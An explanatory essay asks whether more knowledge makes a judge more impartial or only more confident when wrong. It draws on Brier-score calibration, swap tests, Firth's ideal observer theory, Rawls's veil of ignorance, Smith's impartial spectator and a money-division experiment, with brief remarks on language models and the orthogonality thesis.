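# Does More Knowledge Make a Judge More Impartial, or More Confident When Wrong?

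## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Moral philosophers have long asked whether knowledge makes a judge fairer. Psychologists and legal scholars later asked the same question about human experts, and computer scientists now ask it about artificial intelligence, since a program that can read a case file can also decide the case. In this debate, a "judge" is any person or program that has to reach a verdict that could be right or wrong. This includes doctors making diagnoses, forecasters and examiners, as well as judges in court.

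Many people assume that the best-informed judge is the fairest. Aristotle held an early version of this view. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he wrote that "each man judges well the things he knows", and that a person with an all-round education is a good judge in general. Some modern philosophers went further and argued that what is right depends on the reactions of an ideal observer, an imagined judge who knows every non-moral fact and has no stake in the matter. But Aristotle also wrote that knowledge "brings no profit" to people who live as their passions direct, whether they are young or immature adults.

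The rival worry is that added knowledge mainly gives a judge better reasons for a mistake. A judge who already leans towards one side can use her learning to build the case for it. She knows more precedents, so she can find one that suits her, and she is quicker to see how to explain away an awkward piece of evidence. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means reasoning steered towards a conclusion the reasoner already wants. It can also happen more innocently, when an honest judge reads a thicker file and feels surer but is right no more often than before.

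At least one AI developer, Anthropic, treats knowledge and good values as separate things. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues) describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It traces most foreseeable bad behaviour in AI models to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. This is a developer's view and doesn't prove anything, but if it is right, a model could gain a great deal of knowledge and keep whatever was wrong with its values.

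### What "more knowledge" can mean

Suppose a homeowner and a builder are in dispute over a leaking roof, and someone proposes that the judge should know more. The court could act on this in several ways. It could supply more case information, meaning details about this roof and these parties. These might include photographs, the invoice and that week's weather, and perhaps the builder's religion and a rumour that the homeowner often sues people. It could appoint a judge with more general expertise, meaning training and experience that apply to every case in a field, such as twenty years of hearing building disputes. It could add reasoning without adding information, by giving the judge a week instead of an hour or by choosing someone better at weighing evidence. If the judge is an AI program, the court could replace it with a larger or more capable one.

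Each of these carries its own risk. Case information can reveal the parties' identities to the judge. General expertise brings habits from earlier cases, and those habits may not suit the present one. Extra reasoning helps a judge justify a conclusion already reached as much as it helps a judge find the right one. Evidence that one kind of addition improves judgment is therefore weak evidence that the others do.

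*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text to do language tasks such as translating, summarising or answering questions. The model contains a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Those strengths are among the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. A model's size is its number of parameters. In pre-training, developers run huge quantities of text through the network while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. The resulting model predicts text well but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into one by training it further on selected examples and rewarding the outputs they want.

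The source of the reward matters a good deal for judging. In one common method, it comes from people's preferences between answers, and people may prefer an answer because it agrees with them. In another, it comes from a check that anyone can repeat, such as whether a sum is correct, but few disputes between neighbours can be checked this way.

Capability means how well a model performs across a broad set of tests. For years it rose mainly because developers built bigger models and trained them on more data. Since January 2025, Bengio and colleagues report, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, which lets a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. A "more capable" model may therefore have more general knowledge, reason for longer, or both, and a comparison between two models often cannot separate these differences.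 What a model knows about a particular case still depends on what the user types in. Higher capability also does not guarantee a better result on every task. Researchers call it inverse scaling when performance on a task falls as a model becomes larger or more capable, or is given more time to reason.

### Accuracy, calibration and the Brier score

Accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that are right. Measuring it requires an independent way of knowing the right answer. Forecasting provides one, since we can check whether it rained, but moral disputes mostly do not.

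Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often they are right at that level of confidence. A well-calibrated judge who says "80% sure" about each of a hundred verdicts gets about eighty of them right. A judge is overconfident when their stated confidence is higher than the rate at which they are right. This can happen at any level of skill, and a very poor judge who admits to guessing is not overconfident.

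A single number that responds to both accuracy and calibration comes from weather forecasting. For a yes-or-no judgment, let p be the probability the judge gives that her verdict is right, and let y be 1 if it turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong. The Brier score for that judgment is

(p − y)²

and the score for a set of judgments is the average, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains. Lower is better. A judge who is certain and right scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong scores 1. The meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his original scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are double those of the simpler version. J. Frank Yates later described the score as by far the most widely used measure of its kind.

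A judge who states 90% confidence in every verdict and is right 70 times in 100 receives a penalty of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each correct verdict and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for each wrong one. Her average penalty is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If she had stated 70% confidence in the same verdicts, her average would have been 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Someone who knows nothing and states 50% confidence every time also averages 0.25. On this measure, the first judge's overconfidence cancels the whole advantage of being right 70% of the time.

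A little algebra shows where the loss comes from. If a judge always states p and is right at a rate q, the average score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part depends only on how often she is right. The second is the penalty for miscalibration, which is zero when p equals q. In the example, the first part is 0.21 and the penalty is 0.2² = 0.04. Whatever her skill, the judge therefore does best on average by stating her real chance of being right. Brier wrote that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he puts down only certainties without the skill to justify them.

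However, good calibration alone is not very useful. In Brier's illustration, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another does best by saying 30% every time. Those forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella, and they score 0.42 on Brier's scale. The ten forecasts in his example, which did distinguish wet periods from dry ones, had a better score of 0.19.

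### Impartiality and the swap test

Philosophers have mostly defined impartiality by what it excludes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002, revised 2026) takes its basic definition from Bernard Gert. In his account, a person is impartial towards a group in a certain respect when their actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of the group gain or lose from them. Impartiality is therefore always relative to a particular group and a particular respect. The entry gives the example of a professor with children who sits on a hiring committee. She may be impartial between the candidates, and between her children in the care she gives them, while properly caring more for her own children than for other people's.

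In *Impartiality*, Cullity (2013) calls a judge's deliberation impartial when the judge's own interests, preferences or loyalties do not unduly influence it. But outsiders cannot see deliberation, and the judge's own report of it is poor evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, research on implicit bias strongly suggests that people who believe themselves unbiased may be fooling themselves.

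A swap test avoids the problem because it uses only verdicts. The tester changes one irrelevant feature of a case, such as who the parties are or who is asking, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the verdict changes. If x is the facts that should count, and a and b are two versions of a feature that should not, an impartial judge gives the same verdict on (x, a) and (x, b). When the judge states probabilities, the difference between the two measures how partial she is.

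A human judge would remember the first version, so researchers usually assign the versions to different people at random and compare the groups. This measures average bias but can miss individual biases that cancel out, as when half the judges favour locals and half favour newcomers. A researcher can give a language model both versions in separate conversations. But models sometimes give different outputs for identical inputs, so a fair comparison needs many runs of each version.

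In the swap test, a feature is "irrelevant" if it ought not to count, even if it carries information. Suppose newcomers to a town make false claims more often than locals. A judge who trusts every newcomer less might become more accurate and better calibrated, but she would still fail the test. Giving a judge more information about a case can likewise improve her accuracy and calibration while making her fail the test.

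The test also can't establish which features are irrelevant. John Stuart Mill described impartiality as being influenced only by the considerations that ought to influence the case, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests this description may be circular. The philosopher Brad Hooker offers a way out for disputes under a rule. He holds that a judge applies a rule with partiality when partiality sometimes guides her and this conflicts with the distinctions the rule makes pivotal. A building contract makes the date and quality of the work pivotal and doesn't mention the builder's religion, so it is fair to swap the religion. When people disagree about what should count in the first place, a swap test has no agreed features to hold fixed.

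A judge can pass this test and still decide badly. A court that jailed every accused person for a year, guilty or innocent, would pass any swap of names. A coin toss would also pass over many cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a parent who has promised an heirloom to one of two sons, then tosses a coin to decide which of them inherits it. The toss favours neither son, but it is the wrong way to decide because the parent has already made a promise.

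### Calibrated but partial, impartial but overconfident

A judge can be perfectly calibrated and still be partial, as an invented example shows. She hears 200 claims for damages and upholds any claim she thinks more likely than not to be true. Locals bring 100 of them, with fairly weak files, and 60 of these are true. Newcomers bring the other 100, with stronger files, and 80 of these are true. She adds ten percentage points to the probability for a local and takes off ten for a newcomer, so she gives every claim a 70% chance of being true and upholds them all. Her calibration is perfect because 140 of the 200 claims, exactly 70%, are true.

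If we swap the names, the weak file that got 70% with a local's name gets 50% with a newcomer's, and the claim fails. Her record could not have shown this, because the two errors cancelled out in it.

Her colleague works from files with every name removed, so swapping the names can't change his verdicts. He says he is 95% sure each time and is right in 60 cases out of 100. His Brier score is about 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 he would get by always saying 50%. He is impartial between the parties but badly overconfident, and the people he wrongly rules against will be told there was hardly any doubt.

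### Confidence when wrong

The position of those losing parties also depends on the judge's confidence when wrong, which is how sure she is in only the cases she gets wrong. This differs from her error rate, which measures only how often she is wrong, and one can rise while the other falls.

This example compares a hypothetical judge before and after a training course. Her court sends every verdict below 80% confidence to a second judge. The table also includes another possible result of the course, in which she learns to tell clear cases from doubtful ones.

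| | Stated confidence | Right out of 100 | Brier score | Average confidence when wrong | Errors sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% in every case | 70 | 0.21 | 70% | 30 of 30 |
| After training | 90% in every case | 90 | 0.09 | 90% | 0 of 10 |
| After training, with doubtful cases recognised | 100% in 75 cases, 60% in 25 | 90 | 0.06 | 60% | 10 of 10 |

She is perfectly calibrated in all three rows. In the second row she makes a third as many mistakes as before, but all of them now escape review because nothing distinguishes them from her correct verdicts. Rising confidence when wrong therefore doesn't prove overconfidence, since it can result from real improvement. Whether it does harm depends on what other people do with a confident verdict, and on whether the added knowledge also taught the judge which of her cases were hard.

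## Firth's ideal observer, who knows every fact

The American philosopher Roderick Firth gave the most detailed account of a judge who knows everything. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), he tried to explain what people mean when they call an act right or wrong. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* quotes the general form of Firth's answer, which is that an act has a moral property if any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. For rightness, the reaction is a kind of approval.

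Firth's ideal observer doesn't have to exist. On his analysis, an act can be right even if no such observer is there to approve of it, just as a sugar lump is soluble even if nobody ever drops it in tea. Kawall (2006) explains in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* that theories of this kind hold that acts are right because the observer would approve of them, so the observer isn't detecting a rightness that was already there.

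Firth used "absolutism" to mean that moral words keep the same meaning whoever uses them. If "the bill was unfair" meant only "I disapprove of the bill", a homeowner and a builder who argued about it would each be reporting a feeling, and both could be telling the truth. On Firth's analysis, they make opposite claims about the same ideal observers, so they can't both be right. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends his theory on this ground.

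### The observer's six traits

Firth's ideal observer knows every non-moral fact and is omnipercipient, disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth accepted that any plausible description of such a being would be "a partial description of God".

Firth's ideal observer is omniscient because a judge who lacks relevant facts can reach the wrong verdict. A judge who doesn't know that the roof leaked before the builder arrived, for example, may wrongly blame the builder. The observer's omniscience covers only non-moral facts. Taliaferro (2005) points out in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* that the theory would otherwise be circular, since it would define right acts as those approved by someone who already knows which acts are right.

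Firth required the ideal observer to know every non-moral fact, not just the relevant ones, because using "relevant" in the definition would make it circular (Campbell, 2018, *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*). A fact is relevant to an act if knowing it would change the ideal observer's reaction, so we would need the observer to define relevance and relevance to define the observer. The philosopher Richard Brandt suggested avoiding this by starting with a disinterested, dispassionate and otherwise normal person, and counting as relevant any fact that would change that person's reaction.

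Firth replied with an example in which an observer knows that a man and a woman are not married, but not that they are engaged. Learning that the man has married someone else doesn't change the observer's reaction, so the marriage looks irrelevant even though it breaks a promise. Campbell repairs Brandt's test by running it in every possible order. We give the observer all the facts, remove them one at a time, and count a fact as relevant if removing it changes the reaction in any of the orders. Three facts can come in six orders and ten facts in more than three million, so nobody could run the test on a real case, but it defines relevance without circularity.

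On this test, a fact is relevant if learning it would change the observer's verdict. If the observer disliked the builder's religion, learning of it would change the verdict, and the religion would count as relevant. Knowledge alone therefore does not separate the facts that should count from those that should not. Brandt avoided this problem by making his observer disinterested and dispassionate from the start.

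Omnipercipience is the power to imagine facts vividly. Firth thought people treat strangers worse than their brothers and sisters largely because they can't picture a stranger's joys and sorrows as well. His observer simultaneously pictures all the actual facts and the consequences of every possible act, as clearly as if perceiving them. A human judge, by contrast, might read that a family slept under a leaking roof for a month and feel very little.

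A disinterested observer is "entirely lacking in particular interests", so she has no stake in how any particular person fares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets "dispassionate" as unable to feel any emotion. Firth wanted both traits because prejudice often works through self-interest and feeling. Critics find such an observer chillingly indifferent. Being dispassionate is also in tension with omnipercipience, since it is hard to see how someone incapable of emotion could vividly imagine grief. Jonathan Harrison, an early commentator, would have allowed the observer some passion.

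A consistent observer does not approve of an act on Monday and condemn the same act on Tuesday. The last trait, being otherwise normal, gives the observer human reactions, since a being with perfect information and no human psychology might approve of nothing.

In the eighteenth century, David Hume and Adam Smith had described less idealized judges. Hume said that a man who calls someone "my enemy" speaks only for himself, whereas a man who calls someone "vicious" expects others to agree and has to adopt a point of view he can share with them. Smith wrote that we should weigh our interests against another person's with "the eyes of a third person" who has no connection with either side. This impartial spectator feels sympathy and knows the facts of the case, but he isn't omniscient. Ben-Moshe prefers him to Firth's observer because real people can build his point of view from their dealings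 with one another.

### Whether knowing everything would make the observer impartial

Firth listed disinterestedness separately from omniscience, which would have been unnecessary if impartiality followed from knowledge. He seems to have done so deliberately. When he asked whether the observer must also be loving and compassionate, he answered that these virtues help a judge only through the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them, and that those two qualities "can be independently attributed" to the observer.

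The argument that impartiality follows from knowing every fact relies on imagination. I know from my own life what pain is like. If I could imagine your pain as vividly as I feel mine, I would find it just as bad. The only remaining difference is that it is yours, and I am no more important than you are, so I ought to care about both equally.

Campbell thinks the weak step in the argument comes near the end. By imagining your pain, I can learn what it is like, but not that I am no more important than you. A vindictive observer could use the same vivid picture to work out how to hurt you. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick firmly believed in equal concern, but he did not derive it from information. He thought it self-evident that one person's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". He then needed a second principle, that a rational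 being must aim at the good in general. Thomas Nagel accepts the first principle but doubts whether it should dominate practical reasoning, since each of us also has our own life to live.

R. M. Hare, whose own ideal judge was an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge, tried to close the gap between knowledge and impartiality. He argued that I don't fully know what your suffering is like unless I come to want, as strongly as you do, that it should stop if I were in your place. But a torturer knows that he is not in his victim's place and never will be. Hare answered that moral judgments have to be universal, so the torturer must judge the act the same way whichever position he occupies. That may be true, but it adds a requirement of impartiality to the knowledge, and a torturer who doesn't care about making moral judgments can ignore it.

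It seems easy to describe someone who knows every fact and still takes sides. Suppose two sick children need a medicine and there is only one dose. The mother of one child knows every fact, including exactly how much the other child will suffer without the medicine. She can picture every hour of that suffering, and she gives the dose to her own child. Many people would not blame her, although they would object if she were the official in charge of the medicine. A fully informed sadist seems equally possible, since he enjoys having a vivid sense of his victim's pain.

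A defender of the derivation can insist that the sadist hasn't really imagined the pain, because anyone who had would be moved to stop it. Evidence that doesn't already assume this is hard to find. If we count imagination as complete only when it produces concern, we have put concern into the definition of omnipercipience instead of deriving it.

A sadist who enjoys everybody's suffering equally is a further problem for Firth. He has no favourites, and swapping the parties' names would never change his verdict, so he could be both omniscient and disinterested. Richard Henson raised a related objection in 1956, when he saw no reason why an observer with Firth's traits would prefer people to be happy rather than unhappy. Firth's remaining defence is that the observer must be otherwise normal, and normal people are not sadists. Campbell replies that if some accident killed everyone else, the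 sadists would be the normal ones, and that moral value should not depend on who happens to be alive. We could define "normal" permanently by people as they are now, but it would only be luck that they are suitable. Campbell prefers to state the missing requirement openly, and defines an observer who cares impartially about the welfare of all conscious creatures for its own sake.

Among real people, imagination and concern may still tend to go together. Campbell thinks they do, but offers this only as a plausible guess about cause and effect. Ben-Moshe gives the example of John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In a 1788 essay, Newton answered the claim that Africans were savages by recalling that he had often slept in their towns, in a house full of trade goods with only a mat for a door. He also asked readers to imagine the terror of captives who had never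 seen the sea and feared that their captors meant to eat them.

Newton's essay suggests that facts and sympathy together can overcome prejudice, but it doesn't show that the facts alone were enough. Newton had gathered much of his knowledge while he worked in the slave trade, and Ben-Moshe allows that Newton's religious conversion may partly explain the change. Concern doesn't always require imagination, either. Campbell describes a friend who loathes beetroot and may never have imagined enjoying it, but who buys Campbell beetroot crisps because he knows Campbell likes them.

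### Whether facts can settle anyone's aims

An older dispute about reason and desire underlies the argument about the sadist. Followers of Hume hold that people can use knowledge to work out how to get what they want, but not what to want in the first place. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Michael Smith (2025) describes how the emotivists, who took moral judgments to express feelings or desires rather than beliefs, applied this to moral disagreement. Suppose I favour democracy because I want less pain in the world and think democracy reduces it. You could change my mind by showing that it doesn't. If I didn't care about pain, you would have no factual mistake to correct and could only try to change my feelings.

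Smith reports that this came to seem incredible after the Second World War, because it implied that the Allies and the Nazis differed fundamentally only in their basic desires, and that truth had no bearing on the difference. However, philosophers' dismay at this conclusion doesn't show that it is false.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a similar view in a 2012 paper on artificial intelligence. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A machine could understand human suffering better than any person does and have no aim except to make paperclips. The thesis concerns what is possible. It doesn't predict which goals a machine will have, and it is compatible with training that reliably produces both intelligence and good aims.

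Philosophers on the other side think that a fully informed and rational agent would be moved by moral considerations. Michael Smith defended a version of this view in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He imagined agents with no false or missing beliefs, whose desires were general, coherent and unified. He granted that two such agents might seem to want quite different things without being incoherent. To keep morality objective, he added that desires count as justified only if everyone in that ideal condition would share them, and he argued that they would. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he calls this route "a dead end". He still believes that reason supports morality, but he now tries to show it from what it is to be an agent, a being able to know the world and satisfy its desires in it.

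Even if the 1994 argument had worked, it would have depended heavily on the demand for coherent and unified desires, which a judge does not acquire by learning more facts. Some rationalists make the simpler claim that anyone who knew an act was wrong would be moved not to do it. That can't help Firth, because his observer starts with no moral knowledge.

### Two ideal observers who disagree

Brandt sympathised with Firth's approach but thought that two observers might have all the traits Firth required and still disagree. "Otherwise normal" people grow up in different cultures, and their upbringing may shape what they approve of even after they have corrected every mistake of fact. Brandt found a possible example during his fieldwork among the Hopi people of Arizona. Many of them seemed untroubled by children's games that injured birds, and he could not explain their attitude by a difference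 in factual beliefs, such as thinking that birds feel no pain. He came to defend a relativist version of the theory.

Firth kept the absolutist version, which already covers disagreement between ideal observers. An act is right only if every ideal observer would approve of it. If one approved of an act and another condemned it, the act would be neither right nor wrong, and anyone who called it either would be mistaken. Moral words would keep a single meaning, but if ideal observers often disagreed, very few moral judgments would be true.

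No one can test whether ideal observers would agree with one another. According to Taliaferro, Thomas Carson adapted the theory to allow for disagreement among them, while Taliaferro had argued in 1988 that there is no reason to expect any. Carson's version, as Ben-Moshe quotes it, allows for some moral questions to have objectively correct answers and others not to. If Carson is right, two judges who both know every fact could still disagree about a dispute, and more evidence would not bring them to agree.

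### One mind comparing many lives

In some theories, the informed judge decides only what is good for one person. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains their appeal. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they would make each other miserable. Someone else may have no desire for pineapple because he has never tasted it, though he would love it. What people actually want is therefore a poor guide to what is good for them, and what they would want with full information seems a better one.

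Peter Railton developed an influential version in 1986. On his account, a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her actual, less informed self to pursue. This adviser needs to know what it would be like to live each possible life, but she doesn't need to be impartial, because she is concerned with only one person's life.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that no single mind could fully appreciate all the different lives a person might lead. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, contrasts choosing between ice cream flavours with choosing between lives. A person can taste liquorice ice cream and then peach and remain the same person. But she has to be sympathetic to appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, and obtuse to appreciate a life of determined obtuseness. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would be too changeable to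 have a settled personality with which to prefer one of them.

Sobel had raised a similar difficulty in 1994, before he wrote in defence of idealized desires. If the adviser lives the lives one after another, her memories of the earlier ones distort her experience of the later ones. Someone who remembers life in a big city can't experience village life as a villager who has never left does. We might have her forget each life before she begins the next and restore all her memories at the end, but then we have no reason to think she would weigh the lives well.

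Norlin concludes that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that a more modest theory, which asks only what a person would want if she knew all she was capable of knowing, would avoid the objection. Campbell offers a different reply, in which the observer doesn't relive anyone's experiences and only needs to know how much each one raises or lowers welfare. Firth can't easily use either reply, because he required his observer to picture everything vividly and at once, for everybody.

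Rosati also asked why a real person should care what her better-informed self wants. A tactless woman's better-informed self, for example, has to empathise with her friends to understand how she hurts them. If the woman herself lacks empathy, she may care no more about what that self wants than someone who hates chocolate cares about what a chocolate-lover wants. Similarly, the losing side in a lawsuit could ask why they should care about a verdict that rests on concerns they don't share.

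### Why idealize at all?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005), which Sobel summarises, raises a more basic question. If I want to know the time, it makes sense to put a new battery in my watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading made it that time, any reading would be correct, and there would be no reason to improve the watch. Firth's observer is like a watch in perfect working order. We want a judge to be informed and unbiased because we think such a judge is more likely to find the right answer, but on Firth's theory there is no right answer until the observer reacts.

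Enoch considers the reply that idealized reactions match our moral convictions better than actual reactions do, but he thinks a theory needs more support than that. Harrison had already made the complaint more bluntly, comparing the procedure to a rigged election. If we reject any observer who disapproves of what we approve of, and redefine "ideal" until one agrees with us, we are judging by our own convictions.

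Sobel answers that information gives a person an accurate idea of what she is choosing. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, she would clear her palate between flavours and be equally hungry for each. The test wouldn't assume that any flavour is the right one. This answer is persuasive about a person's own good, which is all Sobel set out to defend. It explains why Firth's observer should know the facts and imagine them clearly, but not why she should be disinterested, since a mother who favours her own child can have a perfectly accurate idea of what she is choosing.

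Ben-Moshe admits that his version assumes impartiality, and justifies this by saying that we already associate morality with it. Campbell also acknowledges using moral convictions to design an observer, and regards the result as a proposal for improving our moral concepts. Enoch concedes that his objection is much weaker against theories offered as proposals of this kind. But if a philosopher builds impartiality into the observer, the observer's impartiality can't be evidence that knowledge leads to impartiality.

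Joe Carlsmith raised a version of Enoch's question in a 2021 essay, *On the Limits of Idealized Values*. A person who wants to follow her idealized self has to decide how to idealize. She could imagine herself with more information, with more time to think, or after centuries of living and arguing with others, and these selves might want incompatible things. If no independent truth determines which self to follow, she has to choose using her present values, which the idealized self was supposed to correct.

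### Predicting the verdict of an omniscient judge

Even if these problems have answers and an ideal observer's verdict determines what is right, ordinary people still have to find out what that verdict is. Linda Zagzebski accepts that a person can become more impartial by effort, but finds it much harder to imagine being omniscient. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, explaining why Hume would have rejected such a standard, adds that our guesses about an all-knowing observer's reaction would differ just as much as our guesses about an act's long-term effects, which would make the observer useless for settling arguments.

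Kawall replies that we don't need to occupy the observer's point of view to predict how the observer would react. Zoologists can predict how a bat will react without being able to echolocate themselves. He also distinguishes a standard of rightness, which the theory provides, from a method for making decisions. People can still decide by talking to those affected, asking others to point out their biases, or taking the advice of someone wise.

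Kawall thinks we have no reason to believe that the observer would care about strange facts, such as the weather on a planet orbiting Alpha Centauri, though it is conceivable. He points to admirable people such as Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for homeless people in New York in 1933. She knew a great deal about poverty, and nothing suggests that she considered the movements of distant comets when deciding to help.

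All this assumes that a person can have knowledge by being reliably right, even if she isn't certain and can't prove that she is reliable. Many philosophers accept that view, but it is of limited help in choosing between judges. We have no list of the ideal observer's past verdicts to check a judge against. Choosing Day as a model also requires that we can already recognise a good person.

Kawall accepts that people will sometimes lack a crucial fact, and in those cases he distinguishes right acts from justified ones. A judge who investigates carefully but is fooled by an exceptionally good liar gives the wrong verdict, but she is justified in giving it and doesn't deserve blame. A lunatic who tries to poison a village by putting fluoride in its water, and instead improves everyone's teeth, does the right thing without justification.

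### Judges who know a great deal but not everything

Even if we accept Firth's theory, a judge who knows more isn't necessarily closer to the right verdict. Suppose the facts about the leaking roof come out one at a time. First the judge learns that the builder used cheap tiles, and she blames the builder. Then she learns that the homeowner had insisted on cheap tiles, and she blames the homeowner. Then she learns that the builder had falsely assured the homeowner that the cheap tiles were just as good, and she blames the builder again. The second fact moved her away from the fully informed verdict. A judge who weighs evidence properly can expect extra facts to help on average, but Firth's theory covers only the verdict she would reach if she knew every fact.

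The theory also does not support deferring to someone merely because she is well informed. A judge who studies the case for another month gains in only one or two of Firth's six traits. If the builder is her brother-in-law, more study will not remove that conflict of interest, and the other judges would have better reason to trust her if she handed the case to a colleague. John Rawls went further by proposing that people choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", which deprives them of the knowledge they could use to favour themselves.

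Firth's theory also doesn't help a real judge decide how confident to be, because his observer has no doubts about the facts. The judge who knew two facts about the roof could have cited both in support of the wrong verdict. To be well calibrated, she would have had to estimate how likely a third fact was to change her mind.

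## Choosing fair shares with and without knowledge of one's own position

John Rawls and Adam Smith gave opposite advice on how to judge fairly. Rawls would take away a judge's knowledge of her own place in society, while Smith would pick a judge who has no stake in the matter and tell her as much about it as possible. Economists have since tried versions of both methods on students, usually by asking them to divide money.

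### What the veil of ignorance hides

In Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people choose their society's basic principles behind a veil of ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they do not know their own class, race, gender, wealth, intelligence, strength, education, religion, values or psychological quirks. Rawls also hid particular facts about the society, such as its history, population and level of wealth.

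The choosers still have plenty of general expertise, but no case information. They know the accepted findings of economics, psychology and biology, and they know that resources are limited and that people are only moderately generous. They also know that almost anyone needs rights, opportunities, income and the conditions for self-respect, whatever else they want from life.

John Locke's earlier social contract shows what Rawls wanted to prevent. The people in Locke's contract know everything about themselves when they agree on a constitution. Those with property can hold out for good terms, and the rest may rationally accept a state in which only men of property vote, because they still gain from having a government. People behind Rawls's veil can't bargain this way because they don't know whether they own anything.

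A less drastic method would hide only the judge's own identity. She would know what everyone else wanted and would sympathise with all of them equally. Rawls rejected this method mainly because he thought such a judge would add up everyone's satisfactions, as if they all belonged to one person, and could therefore sacrifice a few people for the sake of many. He also thought that the society she was supposed to assess had partly shaped people's desires. If a segregated society has taught most of its members to dislike a minority, a judge who gives every desire equal weight will count that dislike in favour of discriminatory laws.

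### Smith's informed spectator

Smith's impartial spectator develops from ordinary life. In an interview with Cheng (2026), *Nir Ben-Moshe's new book draws on Adam Smith to explore morality*, the philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe explains that other people judge us, and we learn to see ourselves through their eyes. Then we notice that some of them are badly informed or have something to gain. Because we want to deserve approval and not just receive it, we start to imagine how a better-informed person with no stake would see us.

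Frazer (2016), in *Natural and Artificial Impartiality*, points out that Smith's spectators are usually real people, not imagined ones, watching a quarrel that does not affect them. Having no stake doesn't guarantee impartiality, since a bystander may take a liking to one side. But a bystander can judge without knowing who the parties are, which the parties themselves can't do. For example, an orchestra can have candidates audition behind a curtain, and a journal can hide an author's name from its reviewers. A suitable bystander can be hard to find, because each side has a reason to pass off an ally as neutral.

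Ben-Moshe (2021), in *Comprehensive or Political Liberalism?*, defends Smith's spectator against Rawls. He denies that the spectator adds up satisfactions. Smith wrote that a poor man must not steal from a rich one even if the poor man would gain much more than the rich man lost, whereas a judge who only added up gains and losses would allow the theft. Rawls had also complained that the spectator looks at a dispute from outside, when impartiality should be defined from the standpoint of the parties themselves. Ben-Moshe answers that the spectator's standpoint comes from within the parties' own society and shows each person's interests as they look to that person.

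Rawls also objected that no definite principles of justice follow from the spectator's reactions. Ben-Moshe grants that he has not derived any, but adds that Rawls later admitted his own argument was not strictly deductive either. Ben-Moshe expects people who adopted the spectator's standpoint to agree on equal basic liberties and on some protection for the worst off. He also thinks they could agree without sharing a religion or a theory of the good life, which would meet Rawls's requirement that political principles not depend on either.

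The worry about desires shaped by an unjust society is harder to answer, because a spectator formed in such a society may share its prejudices. In the interview, Ben-Moshe distinguishes a "societal" spectator, who applies a society's standards fairly and with full knowledge, from a "universal" one, who judges the standards themselves. In 1930s Germany, he says, the societal spectator might have accepted many prevailing standards, while the universal one would have ruled out discrimination for ignoring some people's interests. The universal spectator's conclusion is right, but it depends on the requirement to consider everyone. Someone brought up among those prejudices could know a great deal about her society and still not notice whom she had left out.

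### Dividing money from three positions

Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010), in *Whose impartiality?*, compared three kinds of judge in an experiment with 192 students at a German university. In each group of four, three members, called stakeholders, would share a sum of money and the fourth would not. An arbitrary procedure gave each stakeholder a low, medium or high position, which determined how much they started with in each of 12 rounds. The three starting sums always totalled 120 units, but the split ranged from 40 each to 0, 20 and 100.

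In every round, each of the four group members saw the starting sums and proposed how to divide another 180 units among the three positions. In the most unequal round, a person who wanted all three stakeholders to finish with the same amount had to give 100 units to the lowest position, 80 to the middle one and nothing to the highest. The experimenters picked one of the four proposals at random and paid the stakeholders accordingly.

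The stakeholders were behind a veil, meaning they did not know which position was theirs. The fourth member was either a spectator or a detached observer. Spectators knew whether their starting sum was low, medium or high. Observers always started with 40 units, so they had no position. Both received 60 units for deciding, whatever they proposed.

| Role | Own position | Stake in the division | Proposals that left everyone equal | Average inequality of final amounts |
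|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detached observer | None | No | 68% | Baseline |
| Veiled stakeholder | Has one, but doesn't know it | Yes | 57% | 45% higher |
| Spectator | Has one and knows it | No | 54% | 68% higher |

Veiled stakeholders who described themselves as keen on risk proposed more unequal divisions, gambling that they would get the best position. Rawls's veil hides even people's attitude to risk, but an experimenter can't hide that, so it can still affect choices behind a real veil. Aguiar and colleagues found no clear link with attitude to risk among spectators or observers. However, the estimated links were only somewhat weaker than among stakeholders, and with 42 people in each of these roles, the experiment could easily have missed a real one.

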